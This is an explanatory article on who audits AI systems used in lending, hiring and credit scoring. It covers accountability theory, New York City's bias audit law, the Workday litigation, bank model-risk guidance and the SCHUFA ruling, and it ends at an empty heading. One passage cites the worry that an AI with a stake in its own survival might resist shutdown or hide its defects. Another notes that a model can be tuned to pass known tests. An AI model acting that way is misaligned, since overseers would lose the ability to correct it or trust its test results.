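# Who audits AI systems that make economic, legal and scientific decisions, and what oversight would require

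## What an audit is, and what it means to be accountable for a machine's decision

AI systems now help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and some courts consult them at sentencing. Some work as AI agents, which plan and act through software tools over many steps without a person approving each one. A company or public body is formally in charge in almost every case, but people outside it may be unable to find out how a particular decision was made or do anything about a bad one. Lawmakers and researchers have increasingly looked to audits to address this problem. An audit is a systematic examination of a system or an organisation against a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion. How much an audit achieves depends on who made the decision, who may examine it, what they can see, which standard they apply and what happens after they report.

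### One refused loan

In an invented but ordinary case, a woman applies to a bank for a loan and is refused the same afternoon. A data supplier had sent the bank her repayment history, which included a missed payment that belonged to someone with the same name. A software company had built the model that estimated her chance of default from this history and her application form. The bank's risk department had chosen the cut-off, and her score fell just short of it. A clerk, who could override the score in exceptional cases, looked at it, saw nothing exceptional and sent the refusal letter.

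Each of them can give a decent and true answer to her complaint even if the refusal was wrong. The data supplier passed on what other lenders reported. The developer, who had never heard of her, sold a model that sorts applicants well on average. The risk department set one threshold for thousands of people, and the clerk followed the procedure.

An audit should therefore examine the decision system, which is the model together with the data, rules, software and people that turn its output into a decision about someone. Here the model may have worked exactly as its makers intended, in which case an examiner who tested only the model would have found no fault.

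Responsibility was dispersed like this long before machine learning. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) described it in public administration as the "problem of many hands". Papers cross many desks, rules outlast the officials who wrote them, and outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. Bovens lists four ways an outside body can assign responsibility. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone below, hold any member responsible for the conduct of the whole (which he thinks is hard to square with modern moral intuitions), or work out each individual's own share. Courts often treat the organisation as the actor because they then don't have to establish who did what, so the refused applicant would pursue the bank.

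### Where accountability breaks when a model decides

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the body to which the actor answers. This is narrower than the way people often use the word, to mean openness or good conduct. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can question both the explanation and the legitimacy of the conduct, and it can pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, which range from fines and disciplinary measures to bad publicity. Bovens requires that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. He does not count transparency as accountability, because publishing documents doesn't oblige anyone in particular to read them and ask questions.

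He was writing about European public institutions, but the sequence fits a private bank well enough, with a court or a banking supervisor as the forum. If a loan officer had refused the woman after reading her file, the forum would ask why, and the officer would point to the missed payment. The woman would show that the payment was someone else's, the forum would find the refusal unjustified, and the bank would have to reconsider.

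When a model makes the decision, the bank still owes the forum an account, but an explanation is harder to give. The bank can report that the score fell below the cut-off, but that only restates the refusal. If the model is a neural network, its developer cannot simply read a reason off the millions of numbers inside it. Software can generate reasons after the fact, but Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that explanations built only from a system's inputs and outputs are often unreliable. Without a dependable reason, the forum has little to question and may end up judging whether the bank followed its own procedure.

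Consequences also fail if one treats the model as the actor. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, points out that a model has no career or professional standing to lose. Engineers can retrain it or switch it off, but this only changes an artefact and does not influence decisions beforehand, as the threat of a sanction does for a person. DeBardeleben grants that developers could build systems that care about their own future, but thinks this would be unwise, since a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. It therefore makes more sense to hold the organisation or some person in it to account, which raises the question of whether blaming them would be fair.

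### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for some machine actions. In his view, a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control. It describes how the machine will behave, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine doesn't behave as the manual describes, the manufacturer is responsible.

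This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an expensive meeting. The lift had adjusted itself to traffic, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do. Such a system learns by trial and error, so errors are part of its design. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

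It is unclear how much of this applies to the loan. A bank can freeze its model before using it and test it on thousands of past applicants, whereas the lift's manufacturer could not test the lift on next week's traffic. Matthias would point out that a frozen neural network is still unreadable and that statistics cannot rule out a particular error. But a bank that knows its model wrongly refuses one good applicant in twenty, and uses it anyway, has chosen that error rate, and it seems fair to hold the bank responsible for that choice even if perhaps nobody controlled this particular refusal. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might have to answer for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

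When an automated system fails, people usually blame someone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) shows how that blame falls on the person closest to the system, even if she barely controlled it. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because she protects the system by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which a newspaper blamed on human error in a headline within two weeks. The operators did make the accident worse by shutting off pumps. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so they inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident and had kept the reactor running.

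*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an AI agent that services loans and proposes freezing accounts. A human reviewer approves three hundred proposals a day, which leaves about a minute and a half for each over an eight-hour day without a break. On the paper's analysis, these approvals are evidence that the company designed its oversight badly, and the company is still accountable for the frozen accounts.

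Blame can also shift to the person who was harmed. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping carried out with a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself, and about a third of them gave the AI some share. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and had everyone divide the fault again without it. Depending on how the shift is calculated, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user in 27 to 73 per cent of the responses that had blamed the AI. The experiment had no comparison group, so it is hard to say how far people would have changed their minds anyway. Still, it is evidence against assuming that the machine's share of the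 blame passes automatically to its owner.

### Can a court always hold the organisation liable?

A natural reply is that the philosophy matters little because the law can make the deploying organisation pay. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) defends a version of this, arguing that every such system pursues an objective some human chose, so a court can trace the design decisions and divide liability among the people who made them, using existing legal tools. DeBardeleben accepts much of this. People hold an autopilot's maker and operator responsible, not the autopilot itself.

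For a licensed bank, the reply is mostly right, because the bank chose the model and the cut-off, can be found, and can pay damages. The word "always" is harder to defend. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that American courts often refuse to treat software as a product. That blocks strict liability, under which a claimant need not prove carelessness, and leaves her with a negligence claim, which requires that the harm was foreseeable. The case law is changing, though. One court let a product claim against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead by separating the chatbot's design from what it expressed. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder case of an autonomous agent for which no responsible owner can be found. Where several companies share the fault, somebody still has to apportion it. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Colorado's 2026 law on automated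 decisions divides responsibility in discrimination cases between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

Even with the doctrine settled, the woman has to discover that a model scored her, suspect that the record behind the score is wrong, and prove it. DeBardeleben argues that liability arrives "mainly as a postmortem fact" unless a company responds to it by setting up preventive controls and keeping evidence before anything happens. In Bovens's terms, an accountability gap exists wherever a consequential decision has taken effect and no forum can make anyone explain it, answer questions about it and face consequences. A solvent bank with good lawyers can leave such a gap open for years because nobody outside the bank knows which refusals were wrong, and audits are supposed to supply that knowledge.

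### What counts as an audit

People use the word "audit" loosely. Casper and colleagues call AI audits a kind of structured evaluation, while Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, suggests calling a product team's examination of its own work "evaluation" or "assurance" instead. The most useful distinction is that an audit applies a stated standard. An evaluation measures something, such as how often the loan model wrongly refuses women and how often it wrongly refuses men. It becomes an audit when someone compares the two rates with a limit fixed beforehand and reports whether the bank stays within it.

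An impact assessment is broader than an audit. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a more open-ended inquiry into how a deployment will affect people and which trade-offs it involves, usually carried out by the deploying organisation itself. The bank might ask what happens to a neighbourhood where its model refuses nearly everyone. A certification is a decision based on an audit. For example, an inspector checks a farm against the organic standard, and if it passes, the farm may use the label.

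The refused applicant instead wants an appeal, which looks at one case and can reverse the decision. An audit of ten thousand refusals might not include hers, and would not grant her the loan if it did. Even if she won her appeal, the supplier could go on mixing up namesakes for everyone who never complained.

Continuous monitoring is the hardest to separate from an audit, since Diakopoulos allows for continuous audits as well as periodic ones. A bank that watches its refusal rate every day and gets an alert when it jumps is monitoring. This becomes auditing once someone compares the accumulated record with a standard and reports a conclusion.

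### Who does the auditing

Internal auditors work for the auditee, the organisation being audited. They know the system and can examine it before launch, but their employer controls what happens to their findings. Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to the company's plans. Diakopoulos says the value of an internal audit depends on the power and independence of the unit that does it.

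An auditee can also hire someone from outside. In 2018 Facebook engaged a non-profit, Business for Social Responsibility, to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. By convention, a first-party audit is a company's audit of its own products, a second-party audit is done by a customer or other contract partner (such as a bank checking a model it is about to buy), and a third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body. "External auditor" usually means anyone outside the auditee, whoever pays. Raji and colleagues reserve "external oversight" for people with no employment or contractual tie to the auditee, which excludes a paid consultant even when the consultant is a third party. Readers therefore need to know who chose and paid the auditor before they can learn much from the label on a report.

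Journalists, academics and regulators have no contract to protect. By convention, the work of journalists and academics doesn't quite count as auditing, yet it has produced some of the best-known findings. The US standards institute NIST tested commercial facial recognition regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. After an outside project, Gender Shades, exposed the problem, NIST did measure them, and reported that some systems misidentified Asian and African American faces as much as 100 times as often as those of white men. Journalists and academics usually have to work with whatever the public can see. Regulators may have legal powers to demand more, but Raji and colleagues found that they had too little staff and expertise to use those powers on AI.

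### What an auditor can see

Access comes in degrees. With black-box access the auditor can send inputs to a system and see its outputs, and nothing more. With white-box access she can inspect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, the values it computes while handling a particular input. Casper and colleagues add a range of grey-box arrangements in between, and also "outside-the-box" access, which concerns the history and surroundings of the model. Applied to the loan, the differences look like this:

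| Access | What the auditor gets | What she might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Scores for any application she makes up | Whether changing only the postcode changes the score |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer | How close a refusal came to an approval |
| White-box | Weights and activations, and the ability to retrain the model | Whether the model relies on a hidden stand-in for ethnicity |
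| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Whether records of namesakes were mixed up from the start |

How much access an auditor needs depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it at least yields concrete evidence about the actual system. It also lets an auditor query a model repeatedly, which she could hardly do with a loan officer. But she sees only the cases she thinks to try, and Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on it without fixing the underlying fault.

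White-box access to the model also leaves out the rest of the decision system. An auditor could study every weight in the loan model and learn nothing about the cut-off, how the supplier matches names, or how often the clerk overrides a score. Different companies hold this information, and each would have to give the auditor access.

### After the report

Even if an auditor gets all of this and establishes that the supplier confuses people who share a name, the auditor cannot correct the woman's record or reopen her application. Bovens noticed the same limit in ombudsmen and public audit offices. They expose waste and recommend improvements but usually cannot enforce their recommendations, so parliament has to put pressure on the minister, and the minister on the agency. Diakopoulos makes the same point about AI, writing that an audit produces information that some forum has to understand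 and use.

A company can ignore an audit or use it as advertising, as Raji and colleagues point out. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups under a civil liberties organisation's test method, but this did not address the complaint that it had collected images of people's faces unlawfully. Oversight requires a standing power to examine a decision system and to change, stop or penalise its use, and an auditor typically has only the power to examine. In the loan example, the other powers lie with the bank's management, a supervisor that can give the bank orders, or a court if somebody brings a case.

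## Hiring tools under New York City's bias audit law

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021 and has applied it since July 2023. Employers who use certain software to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an outsider test it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. There are now several years of evidence on how the law works in practice, including a state audit of the city's enforcement. Over the same years, rejected job applicants have been suing Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, in a federal court that can order companies to hand over documents the city's law lets them keep private.

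### What employers must do

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". According to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, these are software tools that draw on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. City rules narrow the definition to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors.

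Many hiring tools can fall outside that definition. Suppose a retailer ranks applicants by adding up a software score, an interview mark and a written test, each worth a third. The software score counts no more than either of the other two, so the retailer can plausibly conclude that it doesn't need an audit, even if a low software score rules out most of the applicants who get one.

An employer whose tool qualifies must have an independent auditor test it each year for disparate impact, which means that a practice disadvantages one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website and tell candidates in the city that it will use the tool, what the tool assesses, and that they can request an alternative selection process or an accommodation. The city's Department of Consumer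 and Worker Protection enforces these requirements and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. The duties fall on employers and employment agencies, although often a software vendor built the tool and knows far more about it.

### The impact ratio

The central figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. The auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 60 of the women and 80 of the men:

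- selection rate for women: 60 / 200 = 0.30
- selection rate for men: 80 / 200 = 0.40
- impact ratio for women: 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75

Women pass three-quarters as often as men, and 20 more women would have had to pass to match the men's rate. If the tool gives scores instead of passing or failing people, the auditor similarly compares scoring rates between groups. The auditor needs only a list of outcomes and the sex, race and ethnicity of the people on it, not access to the inside of the model, so the ratio is easy to calculate and easy for an outsider to understand.

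It reveals much less about why the gap exists. Fewer of the women may have had the experience that the job requires, or the model may have marked them down for career breaks, and the ratio would be 0.75 in both cases. Nor can it show whether the tool predicts job performance. A program that picked applicants at random from a large pool would pass men and women at nearly the same rate and earn a ratio close to 1, while being useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. (Other fairness measures, which compare errors instead of pass rates, can also disagree with it.)

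The ratio also ignores sample size. If 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men pass, it is again 0.75, but one more successful woman would have closed the gap. Statisticians therefore compare the gap with its standard deviation, which is roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce if the tool passed both groups at the same underlying rate. At the same pass rates with 200 applicants in each group, the gap is about 2.1 standard deviations, and chance would produce one at least that large about once in 28 tries. With 10 in each group, it is about half a standard deviation, which is weak evidence that the underlying rates differ.

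An audit's result also depends on which data it uses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the law allows an audit to leave out some historical data, such as particular periods, as long as the published summary discloses this. In the example, the tool might have passed 20 of 100 women and 45 of 100 men in the first half of the year, then 40 of 100 women and 35 of 100 men in the second. An audit of the second half alone would show women doing better than men. Readers would know that six months were missing, but not that women had done worse in those months. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, discuss difficulties with data reliability, the coverage of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself. They work for Eticas, which built software to automate these audits, so they have little reason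 to exaggerate the law's faults.

The law also sets no passing score. The department's guidance confirms that an employer need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.40, has met the audit requirement and may keep using the tool.

A bad ratio could still hurt the employer in court. In December 2025 New York State amended its Human Rights Law to say expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects alone. A rejected applicant might cite the published figures, and the employer would have to show that the tool is job-related and serves a business necessity, and that no less discriminatory practice would do. Job performance, which the bias audit does not measure, would become one of the main issues.

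### What the auditor vouches for

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that New York City's rules leave much of the method to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two competent auditors could therefore do quite different amounts of work. Readers who see that an outsider has audited a hiring tool will probably still assume that the auditor found it fair.

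*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), whose authors have performed audits under the law, tries to fix this by borrowing from financial auditing. A financial auditor gives assurance that a company's accounts are accurate and follow accounting standards, so a badly run company can still get a clean report. The paper proposes a similar "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor checks a system against a public list of conditions and reports whether it meets them all. Each condition must be precise enough for evidence to settle whether the system meets it. The auditors would need standard training and accreditation and would have to publish at least part of their findings.

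The auditor can run the tests or check evidence from tests the auditee has run. According to the paper, the first approach guards better against rubber-stamping, while the second may be more efficient for large companies with internal audit teams.

This would make bias audits more consistent, and a definite result is easier to act on than a page of ratios. But the criteria have to come from the law, and the law sets no limit on disparate impact. An auditor could properly report that an employer had tested its tool and published the results as required, even if the tool passed half as many women as men. The criterion audit can make a compliance claim trustworthy, but someone other than the auditor has to decide how much disparity is too much.

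### Employers who post nothing

Employers must publish their audit results, so anyone can look for them on a company's website. If there is no audit there, the company may not use such a tool. It may use one but have decided, like the retailer above, that the score doesn't outweigh its other criteria. Or it may be breaking the law. An outsider can't tell which, because they can't see how the company's recruiters weigh the score.

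In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues worked with student investigators to study compliance with the law's early requirements. A missing audit does not prove a breach, since an employer that reads the definition narrowly publishes nothing and looks the same as one with no software. The law also gives employers an incentive to choose that narrow reading, because those that read the definition broadly have to pay for an audit and may publish figures that a rejected applicant can use against them.

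### How the city enforced the law

The department can ask an employer how it uses its software, so it should be able to tell these cases apart. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, reported that the department's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 was "ineffective".

According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state auditors interviewed city officials, read the department's procedures, made test calls to 311, the city's public enquiry line, and re-examined 32 companies that the department had already reviewed. The department had found one problem among these companies. DLA Piper reports that the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They questioned the quality of some bias audits, the independence of bias auditors, the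 data and methods, and the way companies had posted results.

These were potential violations, and one company could account for several. Even so, the gap between one and 17 is hard to attribute to differences of judgement. The auditors found that the department's reviewers had not used its formal enforcement workbook in these reviews, or its arrangement to get technical help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. The sample was also favourable, because all 32 companies had published a bias audit. The department took their names from work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore doesn't cover employers who hadn't posted an audit.

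The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, but three-quarters of the test calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place and never reached it. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department received very few real complaints in two years and had not tried to find out why. In its reply, the department said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it to a mostly complaint-driven approach.

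The point about resources is fair, because inspections cost money, but the claim about compliance is much weaker. Most test complaints were misdirected and reviewers missed most of the potential problems in the material they checked, so the department would probably have seen little evidence of non-compliance even if it was widespread. Candidates cannot easily report the violations the department misses, because they may not know that software scored them if the employer never sent the notice.

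By this stage, state auditors were checking city officials, who had checked the work of private auditors, who had checked the software. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* uses Michael Power's phrase "regress of mistrust" for the way each layer of auditing creates demand for another. In New York the extra layer was worthwhile because the state auditors found problems that city officials had missed.

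The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult its technologists, track whether employers renew their audits each year, and interview employers or watch their tools at work where appropriate. But it declined to fully investigate the potential violations that the state auditors had found, to research why complaints were so rare, or to set up a process for finding violations without them, so enforcement still depends on complaints, which is its main weakness.

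In 2026 the city also passed Local Law 25, which orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026). That June, National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement as something that would follow if the department carried out the recommendations. Connecticut's rules, which start in October 2027, draw on the New York law but require notices to applicants and employees instead of a bias audit.

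### What a lawsuit can compel

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over forty or disabled. One of those tools, Candidate Skills Match, estimates how well an applicant's skills fit a job. Workday denies the claims. It said in a statement that its customers control their own hiring and that its technology looks only at job qualifications (*AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims*, The Spokesman-Review).

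Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those about disparate impact. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants can choose to join. A perfect result on a Local Law 144 bias audit would not rebut that claim, because the audit doesn't cover age or disability. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Lin thought that common evidence could settle whether the system disadvantages people over forty, however heavily particular employers relied on its recommendations. In New York City, by contrast, how heavily an employer relies on a tool can decide whether it needs an audit at all.

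The lawsuit can also uncover more information through discovery, the stage at which a court can order each side to hand over relevant evidence. Workday had to give an outside administrator a list of the employers that had switched on its AI features, according to the trade publication HR Dive. No one can compile such a list from company websites in New York. Workday's list was meant for checking who could join the suit, however, and not for publication.

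*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, summarises Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler's May 2026 rulings on several further demands. She ordered Workday to produce its federal equal-employment records (EEO-1 and OFCCP documents). Workday uses its own tools when it hires, so these records are relevant to what it knew about demographic disparities.

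She refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because under its contracts the data belongs to the employers. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that the employers may have to produce it if subpoenaed. The plaintiffs would then have to seek the evidence from each employer separately.

Beeler also refused to order Workday to release its bias tests. She accepted that attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were done for legal advice, and Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday advertised its bias testing in a public fact sheet and had shown test data for another tool to an external auditor. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, she rejected both arguments, and Judge Lin let the ruling stand in June.

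This ruling could make hiring tools harder to examine. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run their bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that the results stay privileged. A company that follows this advice can test thoroughly for discrimination without outsiders learning the results. The audit law has an advantage here because covered employers must publish at least a summary, without anyone having to sue first. Houston Harbaugh also expects companies to have more trouble claiming privilege over tests run as routine compliance.

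Discovery also depends on lawyers using it. In January, Lin wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that the case might involve hundreds of millions of people. Yet three months after Workday gave them a customer list, the plaintiffs' lawyers had not subpoenaed any third parties.

The plaintiffs asked for class status in September 2026 for claims about race, sex, disability and age. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they say that the disparity in rejections exceeds 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and 15 for women. If the calculations are correct, chance is not a plausible explanation, but the disparity could still be small, because the number of standard deviations also depends on the number of applicants. With about 1.5 million applicants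 in each of two groups, pass rates of 39 and 40 per cent would be 18 standard deviations apart, and the impact ratio would be 0.975. The court will need figures for both the statistical significance and the size of the disparity, as well as evidence about its cause.

The plaintiffs also point to rejections that arrived at night or soon after they applied. The timing suggests automation, but a fixed rule about work permits could produce the same pattern without any AI.

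Workday responds that outcomes depend on the job, the applicant and the employer's decisions. On 10 November 2026, it asked the court not to let the workers proceed as a group, arguing that they cannot show the tools affected them all in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). More than three years into the case, the court has not decided whether the tools discriminate.

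## Credit scoring, bank supervisors and the right to an explanation

Derek Mobley had to sue Workday before anyone outside the company could demand its records. Bank supervisors can demand a lender's records without suing, and American examiners had guidance on credit-scoring models by 1997. Few decision systems get as much expert scrutiny as a large bank's, but that scrutiny exists mainly to protect the bank from losses. A borrower who is refused credit has to rely on other laws to find out why.

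### How a bank checks a model

Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts which borrowers will default. The developers first test it on loans they held back while building it and on loans from a later period. A model that had only memorised its training data would do badly on both.

Validators, who ideally had no part in building the model, then look for faults in it. They check whether the design makes sense and whether the people in the data resemble those who will apply, and they compare the model's predictions with what happened. If the model predicted that 3 per cent of 10,000 borrowers would default, the bank should see about 300 defaults. If 420 default instead, the gap is about seven standard deviations, assuming borrowers default independently, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Borrowers don't default independently in a recession, however, so validators would look at the economy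 before blaming the model. The bank may then have to adjust the model, rebuild it or restrict its use.

Internal auditors check whether the developers and validators did their jobs. They look at whether the validators were competent and free to object, and whether anyone fixed the problems the validators found. They don't normally validate the model again.

A supervisor can inspect all of this work. US law lets examiners look into all the affairs of a national bank and question its staff under oath. In the UK, the Financial Services and Markets Act lets the regulator demand documents and commission a report from an outside expert. Supervisors can also order changes and impose penalties.

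Validators are least able to detect wrong refusals, because they see whether accepted borrowers repaid but not whether refused applicants would have. If the model wrongly rejects nurses on short contracts, the bank will have few loans to such nurses that could reveal the error. It could lend to some applicants below the cut-off as an experiment, or find out whether they repaid other lenders. But it has little financial reason to, because a wrong refusal loses only the profit on a loan, while a wrong approval can lose the money lent.

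### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026, three US agencies replaced the guidance that had shaped this practice since 2011. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from decisions based on a model. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get the model changed.

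The guidance is looser about how a bank arranges validation. The agencies consider the rigour of a validation more important than which part of the bank the validators work in, and they accept that a bank with an urgent need may use a model before validating it. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, states that failure to follow the guidance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

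Some of this is defensible. A small bank with one simple scorecard doesn't need the validation department of a global bank, and the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. But an examiner can no longer object to an untested model simply because the bank skipped a recommended check, and now has to show that the model is unsafe or unlawful.

The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, saying that both are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers other machine-learning models. For the excluded systems, the agencies ask banks to use their own risk management to decide which controls are appropriate. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that this leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves. The OCC wrote in April that the agencies planned to ask for information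 about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future".

### An agent that recommends a refusal

The exclusion matters when a lender's AI agent collects an applicant's payslips and bank statements, enters her income into a conventional credit model and recommends a decision to a loan officer. Suppose the agent misses her second job and enters a monthly income of $1,900 instead of $3,100. The model scores that figure correctly, the agent recommends refusal, and the officer agrees.

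The guidance covers the credit model, and its passages on data quality give validators a reason to ask where the income figure came from. It doesn't cover the agent's choice of documents, its reading of them or its recommendation. The bank could therefore validate the model thoroughly and comply fully with the guidance without ever testing the agent, which made the mistake. A careful bank would test the agent anyway, but the agencies have set no shared standard for examiners to judge that test.

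In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published *Model risk management principles for banks* (SS1/23) in 2023. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to models regardless of the technology used. Their definition of a model includes quantitative methods with qualitative inputs and outputs, so it could plausibly cover an agent that reads documents and writes a recommendation. The PRA also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rules that fall outside the definition, whereas the American guidance excludes fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them.

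SS1/23 gives an examiner more to check in other ways. Validators should have no stake in whether the bank approves a model. A named senior manager is responsible for how the bank manages model risk overall, internal audit reports its findings to the board, and the bank must reassess itself every year and give the PRA the results on request. A bank that buys a model must make sure the vendor's validation meets the bank's own standard. The PRA's definition of model risk also includes breaking the law and damaging the bank's reputation, so a pattern of unlawful refusals would count even if it made money.

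However, SS1/23 applies only to firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. This excludes many smaller lenders, as well as credit agencies, which aren't banks. Compliance is also uneven among the firms it does cover. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) describes banks whose policies rated every AI model as at least medium complexity while their inventories listed some as low. It also warns that checking a model every six months may not be often enough if the model keeps adjusting itself.

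It is less clear whether the old method of validation works on agents. According to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several of the banks and insurers that met with the Bank in late 2025 thought that validation based on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs would not be sustainable as generative and agentic systems spread. They wanted more testing and monitoring of results instead. These firms have an interest in lighter rules, but their point is serious. It lends some support to the American agencies' caution, although it is a better argument for writing a different standard than for having none.

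The British rules have barely changed since. An amendment in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026) clarified only that SS1/23 is not a condition for permission to use internal models. Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, told ministers in an April letter that they intended to build on the principles during the year and were keeping their technology-neutral approach under review.

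### When a score counts as a decision

None of these checks gives a refused borrower a right to see anything. In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

A German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, tried to use these rights after a lender refused her a loan. The credit agency SCHUFA had given the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

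The German court that heard her case saw that she could be left without an explanation. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA owed her no explanation of the logic. The lender might owe her one but couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) closed this gap by ruling that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases".

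Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies without the borrower having to invoke it. An agency can therefore make a decision covered by the article only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the borrower has explicitly consented. If the ground is a contract or consent, the borrower can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own safeguards.

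Whether Article 22 covers the agency depends largely on whether a lender "draws strongly" on the score, and the Court set no percentage for this. If a lender treats the score as one factor among several, the agency may fall outside Article 22, much as a New York employer can avoid a bias audit by giving its software less weight. But SCHUFA cannot choose how much weight its customers give the score, and it may have trouble proving that they give it little.

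### What the agency must explain

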